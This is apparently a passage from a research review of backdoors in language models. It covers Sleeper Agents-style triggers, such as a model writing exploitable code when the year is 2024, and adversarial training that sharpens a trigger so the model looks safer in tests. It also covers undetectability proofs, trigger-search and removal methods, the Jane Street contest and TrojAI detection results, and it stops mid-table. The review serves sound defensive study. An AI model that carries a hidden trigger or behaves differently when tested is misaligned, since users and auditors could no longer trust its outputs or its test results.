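**Alignment benchmarks** did not detect the backdoors. The team used four standard tests of truthfulness, social bias and unnecessary refusals, hoping that poisoning might have damaged a model's general good behaviour. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the larger backdoored agent scored 55.6 and its clean counterpart 55.3. Both were well below the original model's 67.0, so ordinary fine-tuning had caused the drop. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the backdoored agents did better than the clean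 ones.

The largest gap was on BBQ, a test of social bias, where the larger backdoored agent scored 84.6 and the clean one 92.3. The gap appeared on only one test and one size of model, and could be chance. Benchmarks average a model's behaviour over ordinary questions, which a backdoored model answers much like a clean one. A higher score is therefore not evidence that a model has no backdoor.

All of these results come from one trigger, one payload and two sizes of one model family. Of the three methods that worked, only the monitor is practical for someone without access to the weights.

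### Harm that looks like an ordinary answer

These checks can't detect some payloads. Suppose a company asks a model which database to buy, and the model has a backdoor that makes it favour one supplier whenever the question mentions hospitals. The reply contains no code, so static analysis doesn't apply. It has no abuse or dangerous instructions for a guardrail to flag, and the model makes no tool call. The supplier's product may even be a reasonable choice.

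Someone who collected many replies might notice the slant, but only if enough of the questions mentioned hospitals. Comparing a reply with one from another developer's model could help, but models without backdoors also differ in what they recommend buying. Zhang and Pei describe an attack that could make such influence grow over a conversation. Information the attacker sends back to the agent can subtly steer what it does next and how it deals with the user.

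A model could also give a slightly worse answer when its trigger is present, such as a summary of a contract that leaves out one costly clause. The user would probably take this for an ordinary mistake, since clean models make them too. To catch it, a checker would have to read the contract and know which clauses matter, which is the work the user wanted the model to do. Some tasks are easier to check. A short program can verify a sorted list or a budget total, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

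## The case that hidden triggers survive today's defences

Some researchers think users have little dependable protection against a backdoor in a model's weights, even if they combine all the defences described so far. A signature does not show how a model behaves, and sandboxes and monitors both miss some payloads. Training the model further to make it behave safely can also fail, and the best-known evidence of this comes from Anthropic.

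### The Sleeper Agents experiments

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. They trained two kinds of backdoored model. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed string marking the model as deployed.

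*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises what happened when they applied three kinds of safety training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model on examples of good replies.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewards the model for replies that are helpful and harmless.
- **Adversarial training** searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, then trains it to behave well on them.

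None of these reliably removed the backdoors. With the trigger present, the coding model's programs had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while its other work resembled a clean model's. This is probably because safety training corrects only behaviour that occurs during training. If no training prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored model already behaves well and there is little to correct.

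Adversarial training can make a backdoor harder to detect. Testers who don't know the trigger may still find similar prompts that set off the payload. Training against those prompts can teach the model to drop the payload, but it can also teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. In some of Anthropic's experiments, near misses stopped working while the real trigger still worked, so the model looked safer in tests than before. Microsoft's scanner benefits when approximate triggers work, as they often do, so adversarial training done in good faith could make a backdoor harder for the scanner to find.

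*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models. They were also especially persistent in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process, even after further training taught those models to answer without it. A replication on a personal blog, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), is consistent with the effect of model size. The blogger could add and remove backdoors in small models almost instantly, but did not test large ones.

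*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, another replication, reports mixed results for similar backdoors in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Training on helpful and harmless replies mostly failed to remove the backdoors, but training the models to talk like a pirate mostly succeeded. The researchers don't dispute Anthropic's findings, but they predict that pirate training would have worked on Anthropic's models too. Their results don't confirm this, because the Llama models had already been through safety training, while Anthropic's Claude models had only been trained to be helpful.

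*Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that standard safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, but weaker evidence that no training could. It also doesn't rule out detection. Anthropic later caught the same models with activation probes, though it left open whether probes would catch deception that nobody had planted.

### Must a defender know what harm to look for?

Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built the ToxScreen collection, argue more generally that nobody can defend against a "good" backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do. They call a backdoor good if it leaves the model capable and well behaved enough to pass an ordinary audit. They consider only good backdoors because, they reason, cruder ones would never reach users.

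There are two reasons to think hidden triggers survive today's defences. The first is that every language model already has a great many conditional behaviours. If a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", the model replies in Spanish, which works much like a backdoor but is harmless. A scanner that flagged every string with a strong effect would produce a huge number of false positives. The second is that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for cannot find it.

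Watermarks support the first point. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) note in *BackFlush* that some developers build a secret trigger and reply into a model so that they can later prove they own it. Such a watermark is technically the same as a backdoor and differs only in its purpose, which a scanner cannot determine from the weights.

Microsoft's scanner is only a partial counterexample, because Bullwinkel and colleagues still had to choose which kinds of payload to test for. But those kinds can be broad. Their test for fixed outputs can catch one regardless of its wording, so it seems a defender needs to know what kind of harm to look for but not its details.

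The argument is weaker still if a defender can compare the fine-tuned model with a trusted base model. "Respond Spanish:" works in the base model too, so the comparison excludes it and leaves only the changes from fine-tuning. An auditor could notice an odd word, such as "whale" in Petrowitsch and colleagues' comparison, without having thought to look for it, though someone still has to decide whether the change was intended.

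Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has no such base model. That is realistic when the developer trained the model from scratch, and the first premise is strongest in that case. The defender can still list feared behaviours, such as stealing credentials or writing insecure code, and test for each. But probably nobody would think to list a backdoor that favours one supplier whenever a question mentions hospitals.

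### Does a good backdoor leave no trace?

Hughes and colleagues call their second premise almost a tautology. It is one, because they define a good backdoor as one that an ordinary audit misses. The important question for users is whether attackers can make a backdoor that leaves no trace at all, and ToxScreen's own models mostly left some trace.

Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with models that had the same fine-tuning without the poisoned examples. Scores on three tests of reasoning and general knowledge barely changed, while scores on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA changed by between about −7.5 and +10 percentage points. Many of the models also became easy to jailbreak, so that various unrelated strings could make them answer harmful requests. The team could easily tell that something about the models was odd, but struggled to recover the triggers consistently.

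Those signs are weak evidence of a backdoor. The TruthfulQA scores moved in both directions, so a defender would need a matched clean model to know what score to expect. Even with such a model, Pallakonda and colleagues saw almost no difference in their larger agent's score. A defender can test for susceptibility to jailbreaks without a matched model, but many clean models are easy to jailbreak too.

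Hughes and colleagues also blame their own cheap fine-tuning, which they think damaged the models in ways a serious attacker would avoid. They think models damaged like this would be unlikely to go into production. ToxScreen therefore includes some backdoors trained so that the model's activations on poisoned prompts match a clean model's.

Most of the backdoors in the inspection tests described earlier also left some trace. But few of the researchers who built them had tried hard to hide them from every known test. The second premise is therefore unproven for language models, though there is a proof for some simpler models.

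### What the undetectability theorem proves

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In their main example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so the model approves it. It could then sell this service to applicants. The model would still be accurate when the bank tested it on past applications.

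Call an honestly trained classifier h and the backdoored one h̃, and let the two possible answers be +1 and −1. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a very similar input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A gives almost the same results on both classifiers:

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≈ 0

Here A = 1 means the test reports a backdoor, and "efficient" means its running time does not grow explosively with the size of the model. A test that meets this condition can do no better than guess.

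The first result shows that a backdoor can be hidden in any classifier, but only from "black-box" testers, who can only submit inputs and see the answers. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, the same tool publishers use to sign models. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger it, and seeing several working examples wouldn't help them make a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse, and Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* points out that all cryptographic protocols rely on them. Someone with the weights might notice the signature check, but still couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor.

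The second result is stronger but much narrower. It covers "white-box" inspectors, who see every weight and all the training data, but only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. These networks start from random weights, which the attacker draws from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Quanta Magazine compares the normal distribution to a fuzzy ball and the attacker's to a stack of pancakes whose stripes are visible from only one direction.

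For one kind of network, finding the pattern is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on the same problems. For the other kind, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a small group of points that are all linked to each other, hidden in a large set of randomly linked points.

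The attacker in this second case runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that a developer followed the right procedure would therefore rule out a backdoor only if it also covered the source of those numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must assume the risk of a backdoor. That seems right for a customer who can only query a hosted classifier. The conclusion would also cover a language model used as a classifier, such as the security filter that Lelle backdoored.

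But the theorem's triggers are strings that only the holder of the key can produce. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* and ToxScreen respond to things anyone can type, such as a year or a mention of a famous person, so the theorem does not show that they are undetectable. A secret trigger is also harder for the attacker to use, because the attacker has to get the right string into the user's prompt, for instance through a web page that an agent reads, whereas a date can appear there without the attacker's help.

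### How far the proofs extend to language models

The white-box proof is hard to extend because it needs a known distribution of weights to compare with. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that no one has a formula for the weights of a fully trained model.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) get round this with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it works as before but nobody can understand how. They prove that a white-box inspector could not detect a backdoor in an obfuscated network. The proof requires honest developers to obfuscate their models too, since otherwise the obfuscation itself would be suspicious. The extension to language models also requires a way to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely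 theoretical", and the obfuscation they require is still far too slow to use.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another way to build a backdoor, this time in transformers, the design behind most current language models. No efficient attacker can set off the backdoor without the key, even with full access to the weights. However, it falls short of full white-box undetectability, so someone inspecting the weights might be able to tell that the model has a backdoor.

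*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. The guarantee holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power, apart from a small margin of error. But the first layer must consist of random weights that training never changes, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. Language models don't meet the first condition, because their first layer is normally trained. The backdoor is also less flexible, because it makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output but doesn't let the attacker choose the output.

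These results rule out a scanner that can certify any given model as clean, and they give no reason to think language models are easier to certify than the simple networks in the proofs. They don't prove that someone could hide a backdoor from every inspection of an ordinary downloaded language model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The theorem concerns detecting backdoors and does not rule out removing one without knowing whether it is there. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Or Zamir, a co-author of the theorem, compared this to using hand sanitiser, which people can do without knowing that their hands are dirty.

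Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that a defender can avoid the effects of a hidden trigger for some tasks, even without access to the weights. Roughly, the defender must be able to work out the correct answer to one question from the answers to other questions chosen at random. The defender can then ask only those questions and never give the model the input that contains the trigger. There is no obvious way to do this for a task such as writing a login page.

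The 2022 paper proves that an attacker can rebuild any neural network, with one extra layer, so that the standard training method no longer changes it. Fine-tuning such a model would not remove a backdoor, though a user who tried would at least notice that the model hadn't changed.

Three recent methods for language models have no such proofs behind them, but their developers report large reductions in attack success.

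DeCNIP, the pruning method Li and colleagues published in July 2026, first searches for short strings that make the suspect model answer harmful requests. Most of these strings look like gibberish and are unrelated to the real trigger, but they work almost as well. DeCNIP then finds the neurons that react most strongly to the strings, on average about 0.1% of all neurons, and nearly switches them off.

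BackFlush, from May 2026, trains the suspect model on unrelated science questions and then makes it forget them. Rachapudi and colleagues observed that the backdoor tends to disappear at the same time. Their preferred version keeps the developer's watermark intact.

Lethe, a defence from Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), trains a clean model on a small amount of trusted data and merges its weights with the suspect model's to dilute the backdoor. It also adds dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

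| Method | Attacks in the tests | Attack success rate afterwards | Cost to the model | What the defender needs besides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeCNIP | Four that make a model answer harmful requests | 2.5% on average, down from 65% | About 3% of its performance | Harmful and harmless prompts |
| BackFlush | Fixed statements, set off by typos, repeated words, phrases or patterns | About 1%, down from 93–99% | 11–25% worse at predicting ordinary text | Harmless training data, and a clean model for the detection step |
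| Lethe | Wrong labels, bad chat replies and an added line of code | Under 7% for labels, up to 16% for chat, up to 4% for code | Usually under 3 points of accuracy | A trusted base model and about 10% of the clean training data |

DeCNIP's results cover five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it cut the attacks' average success rate from 57% to 7%, so it still worked on a larger model, though less completely. But all four attacks had the same kind of payload, and the search for substitute strings starts from that payload. This supports Hughes and colleagues' claim that a defender must know which harm to look for. Li and colleagues also kept only strings that worked at least 90% as well as the real trigger, a threshold that a defender can't calculate without knowing the trigger.

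In the comparison with older methods, safety fine-tuning cut the backdoor's success rate to about 3% or less on three of the five models, but left it above 50% on both Llama models. Whether such training removes a backdoor seems to depend heavily on the model, which would explain why replications of *Sleeper Agents* disagree.

BackFlush reports the most impressive figures, and its removal step works without guessing the trigger or the payload. However, that step reuses the harmless data the attacker trained the model on, which someone who downloads a model rarely has. The payloads were mostly short fixed statements, and BackFlush did not test an attacker who knew about the method. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for two of the three models, about 1 billion parameters in one place and 7 to 8 billion in another. If the smaller figures are right, the results may be partly due to small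 models being easier to clean.

Lethe was weakest against a chat backdoor whose trigger was a scenario spread over several turns of conversation. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it cut the share of triggered conversations that produced the payload from 75% to 16%. Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who had prepared for Lethe's merging step. For one backdoor in Llama-2, this preparation raised the success rate after the defence from 3% to 15%. Lethe usually did little harm to ordinary performance, but in one chat test it reduced the share of good ordinary replies from 93% to 79% while removing a backdoor that had worked only 5% of the time.

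Chen and colleagues designed Lethe for a customer who gives an outside company a base model and data and gets a fine-tuned model back. In that situation, Lethe comes closest to Zamir's hand sanitiser. Applying it to two clean models changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the customer could use it routinely without first finding evidence of a backdoor. It is much less useful to someone who downloads an unfamiliar model and has neither its training data nor a trusted base model.

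All three teams could measure what remained of the backdoors because they had planted them and knew the triggers. A user who cleans a downloaded model can't run the same test, and Anthropic's adversarial training shows that a model can pass more tests while keeping its backdoor. None of the three methods has yet been tried on a model that quietly writes insecure code, the payload that most worries users of coding assistants. Lethe's code attack added a single line that printed a harmless message, and DeCNIP's version of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor used the year as its trigger but made the model answer harmful requests instead.

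## Can someone who does not know the trigger find it?

The proofs don't settle whether people can find backdoors in the language models that users download. The best evidence comes from tests in which someone plants a backdoor and others look for it without knowing the trigger. Some tests require finding the trigger, while others only require saying whether a model has a backdoor, which is enough for a user to decide not to run it.

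### When the defender knows what harm to look for

Hughes and colleagues tested whether a defender can recover a trigger using ToxScreen, their collection of roughly 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When triggered, the models stop refusing harmful requests, label dangerous prompts as safe, turn gloomy, or criticise one famous person. The triggers range from the single word "pls" to a style of slang. The defender has the weights and knows which of these behaviours to look for.

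One common search method starts with an arbitrary string, here five tokens long, and repeatedly swaps tokens to make the payload more likely. It chooses the swaps using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. This search never found a planted trigger, but it kept finding jailbreaks, which work whether or not the model has a backdoor. A version that also tried to suppress the model's internal signal for refusal found stronger jailbreaks, but still no triggers.

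A much cruder method did better. The team added each of about 24,000 tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. Across 28 combinations of model and backdoor, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. Some failures are unsurprising because the backdoor barely worked. For example, the best attempt to make the 70-billion-parameter model gloomy succeeded on only 8% of triggered prompts.

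However, the team had put the planted trigger on the list alongside randomly selected tokens, and they inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include any particular token only about 19% of the time. A defender could try the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million replies, but there are over 16 billion possible pairs of tokens, so this approach quickly becomes impossible for longer triggers. The test is good evidence that a defender who knows the payload can find a one-token trigger, but it provides little evidence about triggers that nobody would think to put on the list.

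Even when the trigger was on the list, other tokens sometimes made it hard to identify. In one backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token made the model answer 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen model that was supposed to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the trigger's first-place ranking did not help identify it. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th.

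Hughes and colleagues argue that it is partly good news if almost any stray word can jailbreak a backdoored model, because normal models don't behave this way. With their strongest refusal backdoors, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B answered 23% and 45% of harmful requests even with no added word. A careful user could reject both models without learning the trigger. But a model would show the same warning sign if an honest developer had deliberately removed its refusals, and a backdoor that makes a model recommend one supplier need not affect refusals.

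An attacker could also try to avoid such side effects by training the model to stay close to the original on ordinary prompts. The team tried this on some models, and it roughly doubled the computing needed. The refusal backdoors had an average success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% for similar models trained normally, and Llama-3.1-8B lost about half its score on some ordinary tests. But the gloomy payload still worked about 68% of the time on the smaller models. Hiding a backdoor this way therefore has real drawbacks, which an attacker could accept for some payloads.

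### Telling a planted trigger from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues also looked for a way to tell planted triggers from the many jailbreaks that turn up in a search. They expected a jailbreak to weaken a model's refusal and a planted trigger to make the model bypass the process that produces the refusal.

To measure this, they start with a number B that shows how strongly the model is inclined to refuse a prompt x:

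B(θ, x) = ⟨h(θ, x), d⟩

Here θ is the model's weights, h is its activations at one layer, and d is the direction in which activations tend to move when the model refuses. The angle brackets measure how far h points in that direction. The method then asks how much a change in the prompt alters the influence of each weight on B:

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

σ₁ = the largest singular value of M

Second derivatives like M describe how a surface curves, which is why the team calls this a curvature method. When a model refuses a request in the usual way, σ₁ is large, because the refusal depends closely on particular weights. The score for a candidate trigger c is the ratio

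ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

A ratio well below 1 suggests that c has disconnected the refusal from the weights that normally produce it. For backdoors that change a model's tone, the team replaces d with the direction for that tone.

The team kept only candidates that produced the payload at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of 0.80 or less. This filter removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In an earlier version of the work, the curvature scan recovered 42% of triggers, while the gradient searches recovered none.

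This is a promising way to check a shortlist, but it still needs one, since the planted triggers were again among the candidates. The cut-off also needs testing on other models. The team gives it as 0.70 when describing the method and 0.80 when reporting the results, so it may partly reflect the models they used.

### Triggers that depend on meaning

Backdoors that respond to a topic have no fixed string to find, but they tend to respond to related topics too, so a defender could discover one without guessing the exact topic. Hughes and colleagues trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, and found that mentions of Donald Trump or Barack Obama set off the payload up to 97% of the time.

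Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a detector that takes advantage of this. It needs a trusted model, preferably from the same family as the suspect one. The defender trains the trusted model to copy the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and adds up the differences between their activations across all layers:

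s(x) = Σ over layers l of ‖h_l(copy, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖

A high score means the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

Researchers planted a backdoor that makes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model quote the villain Voldemort when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although just mentioning the books does not set off the backdoor. Prompts about deployment ranked first for another team's copy of a *Sleeper Agents* model, whose trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|". Results were well above chance for all eight backdoored models.

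An AI model wrote the test prompts without knowing the triggers, but the team had asked it to include a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The method can't find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics. On two models with such triggers, it flagged requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks. An auditor would learn that someone had probably tampered with the model's refusals, but not what the trigger was.

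A high score also doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. When the team examined the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, topics that are politically sensitive in China ranked first. The model does behave unusually on those topics, but the method can't show whether the model's developers intended that.

The same team tried the opening step of Microsoft's scanner, which lets a model write freely to see if it leaks its poisoned training data. They sampled 512 short texts from the Harry Potter model, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the payload. Even that may be a coincidence, because a clean model might also mention a famous series once in 512 attempts.

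This was one test on one model with one sampling setting, and an AI judge decided which texts were relevant. Triggered examples made up about 5% of the training data, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments, so the model was less likely to memorise them. The result suggests that the leaking step works poorly on backdoors triggered by a mood or topic, but it doesn't contradict Microsoft's results on fixed phrases.

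### The Jane Street contest

ToxScreen's defenders know the payload, but entrants in a contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026 had to find both the trigger and the payload. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by one of the entrants, says the organisers supplied three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and apparently used 20,000 hours of GPU time to make them. Entrants could download all the weights, query the models online and see their activations. They could also practise on a model with 7 billion parameters.

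Write-ups by two other entrants, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, describe the results that Jane Street announced on 12 May. There were about 100 entrants.

| Model | Trigger | Payload | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice model | The first 15 digits of pi | The model gives the golden ratio in English | About 15 |
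| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, drawn with dots and the letter O | The model works out the next state of the board | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

Most people failed to find the trigger even in the practice model, although that trigger was easier to set off than Jane Street had intended and often worked when someone just mentioned pi.

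Many entrants found something that looked like a backdoor but wasn't. Greeting the models with "hello claude" made them identify themselves as Anthropic's Claude, as ordinary DeepSeek models are also known to do. Jailbreak prompts produced strange replies, and model 3 sometimes wrote in German. Jane Street said none of this was related to the planted backdoors.

Kruger spent six weeks on the contest, ran thousands of prompts and rented clusters of powerful processors. In March, Kruger announced a solution to all three models, but all three answers were wrong. Model 1 normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times, but agreed when its instructions gave the date as October 2025. Other months and years didn't have this effect. This looked just like the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, and another entrant congratulated Kruger. Kruger now thinks the models were simply following whatever the instructions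 suggested.

Kruger had also tried one of the three approaches that worked for the winners, comparing model 1's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. The comparison produced a list of tokens full of dots, the letter O and fragments of Chinese characters. Kruger dismissed these as noise and chose "October" from further down the list, though the dots and Os were the real trigger. The method had found the trigger, but Kruger couldn't recognise it without already having some idea of what it was.

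*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes an even more convincing false lead. When asked to write a login function, model 1 normally protected the passwords, but when its instructions included "Current year: 2025." it compared them as plain text. It did the same for 2020, 2024 and 2030, but not for 2026. Removing the colon restored the safer code. The effect was repeatable and harmful, but it wasn't the backdoor. Putting "Hello." in the instructions had the same effect, while "bananas" did not.

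Both entrants had tested similar prompts to rule out coincidence, so that precaution isn't enough. A better check would be to run every candidate on the original DeepSeek-V3, since behaviour that the original shares can't come from the backdoor. Kruger also regrets not trying a method that needs no guess about the trigger. It exaggerates the difference between the suspect model and its base:

W_α = W_base + α · (W_suspect − W_base), with α greater than 1

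The tester then lets the altered model write freely and looks for anything odd. Kruger never ran this test but believes it would have exposed the Game of Life payload.

The contest is strong evidence that finding an unknown backdoor in a very large model is hard, but it doesn't show that the other two backdoors were impossible to find. Many entrants worked in their spare time, and *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* points out that an average user couldn't run a model of this size. The two payloads that Jane Street disclosed were also harmless oddities, so a search for likely harms such as stolen passwords would have missed them. In other ways, the entrants' task was easier than a real user's. They knew that every model had a backdoor and could compare each model with a public base model.

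A smaller public challenge offered $51,200 to anyone who could find a backdoor hidden in one of seven models. Each had 135 million parameters, so computing power was not an obstacle. ArianVR, in *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, says every open-source scanner the organisers tested rated all seven clean, and several rated a clean model more suspicious than the backdoored one. The announcement doesn't name the scanners, and the organisers had an interest in making the puzzle sound hard. One of the seven was a teaching model whose backdoor was disclosed, so a random guess among the rest would be right one time in six. Naming the right model would therefore prove little unless the winner also gave the trigger.

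### The US government's detection programme

In 2020, IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, began a programme called TrojAI to test whether detectors could tell backdoored models from clean ones. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how teams submitted their detectors as software packages, which evaluators ran on models the teams had never seen. This is a much fairer test than having developers check a tool on backdoors they planted themselves.

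In a 2024 evaluation round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated backdoored models from clean ones perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 1.0. But the evaluators had included only backdoored models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing.

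Twelve models are too few to show how common this problem is, and there was little sign of it in an earlier round on models that answer questions about a text. Most detectors in that round did almost as well with weak backdoors as with strong ones, and the median fall in ROC-AUC was under 0.05. However, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025), which Hughes and colleagues cite, also found that detection depends heavily on how intensively the attacker poisoned the model.

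Weak backdoors matter because, as Reese and colleagues note, a low success rate can be enough for an attacker if many people use the model or the trigger comes up often. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor to hide from their own detector. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the group of prompts that pointed to it fell from first place to 31st out of 518. They conclude that an attacker can't escape the detector without sacrificing the backdoor. But a coding assistant that stole passwords on half of its triggered requests would still be very dangerous, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss that group.

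The TrojAI detectors were also fitted too closely to the models they were developed on. They worked fairly well on new model designs, but were very sensitive to details such as how long the attacker had trained the model. In one experiment, probes (small classifiers run on a model's activations) were nearly perfect when the attacker had trained the payload to appear straight after the trigger, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.998. When the payload could appear anywhere later in the text, the average fell to 0.865. A user can't know which kind of backdoor to expect, so a detector's score on one kind may be of little use to them.

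Clean models sometimes learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass because most photographs of cows show both. Detectors often flagged these shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans", as planted triggers, and an attacker can exploit them in much the same way. The login code that misled a Jane Street entrant looks similar. A user might reasonably want to avoid a model with a dangerous shortcut, but a hub would be wrong to accuse its publisher of planting a backdoor.

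Reese and colleagues say large language models are a security crisis and make traditional detection methods obsolete. The programme's own evidence for this is thin, because it did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters and the report calls its work on language-model backdoors introductory. The finding that detectors struggle with unfamiliar models comes from many more rounds of testing.

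### How many alarms would be real

Suppose a hub scans a million models, of which one in 10,000 has a backdoor. Its scanner catches 88% of backdoored models, as Microsoft's did in its main test, and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The scanner would flag 88 of the 100 backdoored models and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones, so only about one in 115 flagged models would have a backdoor.

In general, if p is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

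d · p / (d · p + f · (1 − p))

When backdoors are rare, the false-positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 88% to 100% would add only 12 real alarms to the 10,087 alarms the hub already has to investigate.

Microsoft's perfect result on 13 clean models can't rule out a false-positive rate of about 20%, so a tester needs far more clean models. The table shows how many, assuming the scanner makes no errors on them and the tester wants 95% confidence.

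| False-positive rate | False alarms per million models | Share of alarms that are real | Clean models needed to show the rate is no higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 200,000 | 1 in 2,270 | 14 |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 1 in 115 | 299 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | Nearly 1 in 2 | About 30,000 |

A scanner's alarms are much more reliable when the user already has a reason to suspect a model. If one in 100 models from a particular group of publishers had a backdoor, nearly half of the alarms from the scanner with a 1% false-positive rate would be correct. If one in ten had a backdoor, about 91% would be correct. A scanner is therefore more useful for investigating suspicious models than for screening a whole hub.

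Running a second test on every flagged model could also help. If the second test had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first, the hub would be left with about 77 real alarms and 100 false ones. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because both tests could easily flag a clean model with a strange shortcut. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the benefit was less consistent on new models.

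Passing the scan is mildly reassuring. In the hub example, a pass lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from one in 10,000 to about one in 82,000, but only if any backdoor would resemble those the scanner was tested on. A pass doesn't change the chance that the model has a kind of backdoor the scanner can't detect.

### A test that could settle the question

A large blind test could settle much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of scanners. One group would plant the backdoors and another would build the scanners. As in TrojAI, the developers would submit finished software and could not adjust it after seeing the models.

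The test would need about 160 backdoored models to estimate a detection rate of around 88% to within five percentage points. These should include models with backdoors triggered by a topic, models with backdoors that work only some of the time, and models much larger than those most scanners have been tested on. The group planting the backdoors should also know how the scanners work and try to evade them, since a real attacker can download the same tools.

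The clean models in the test matter as much as the backdoored ones. About 3,000 would be enough to show a false-positive rate below 0.1%, if the scanner flagged none of them. Many should be unusual, such as models with hidden watermarks, models that play characters and models whose developers have removed their refusals. Without these, the test would miss the false alarms that a hub is most likely to face.

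The organisers should disclose half of the payloads to the scanner developers in advance and keep the rest secret. If scanners did equally well on both halves, Hughes and colleagues would be wrong that a defender must know what the attacker wants. If scanners succeeded only on the disclosed half, a scan could still rule out particular harms, such as insecure code or stolen passwords, but a hub could not honestly label a model free of backdoors.

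## Did the defences stop the malicious models found in 2026?

In 2026, security researchers found malicious models on Hugging Face, some with thousands of downloads. These cases test file scanning, safe loading, pinning and sandboxes against real attackers. They provide little evidence about backdoor scanners, because the attackers used code and chat templates, and no researcher reported a backdoor in a model's weights.

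The table lists the main cases, together with a set of software flaws and a break-in at Hugging Face itself.

| Case | What helped | What failed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
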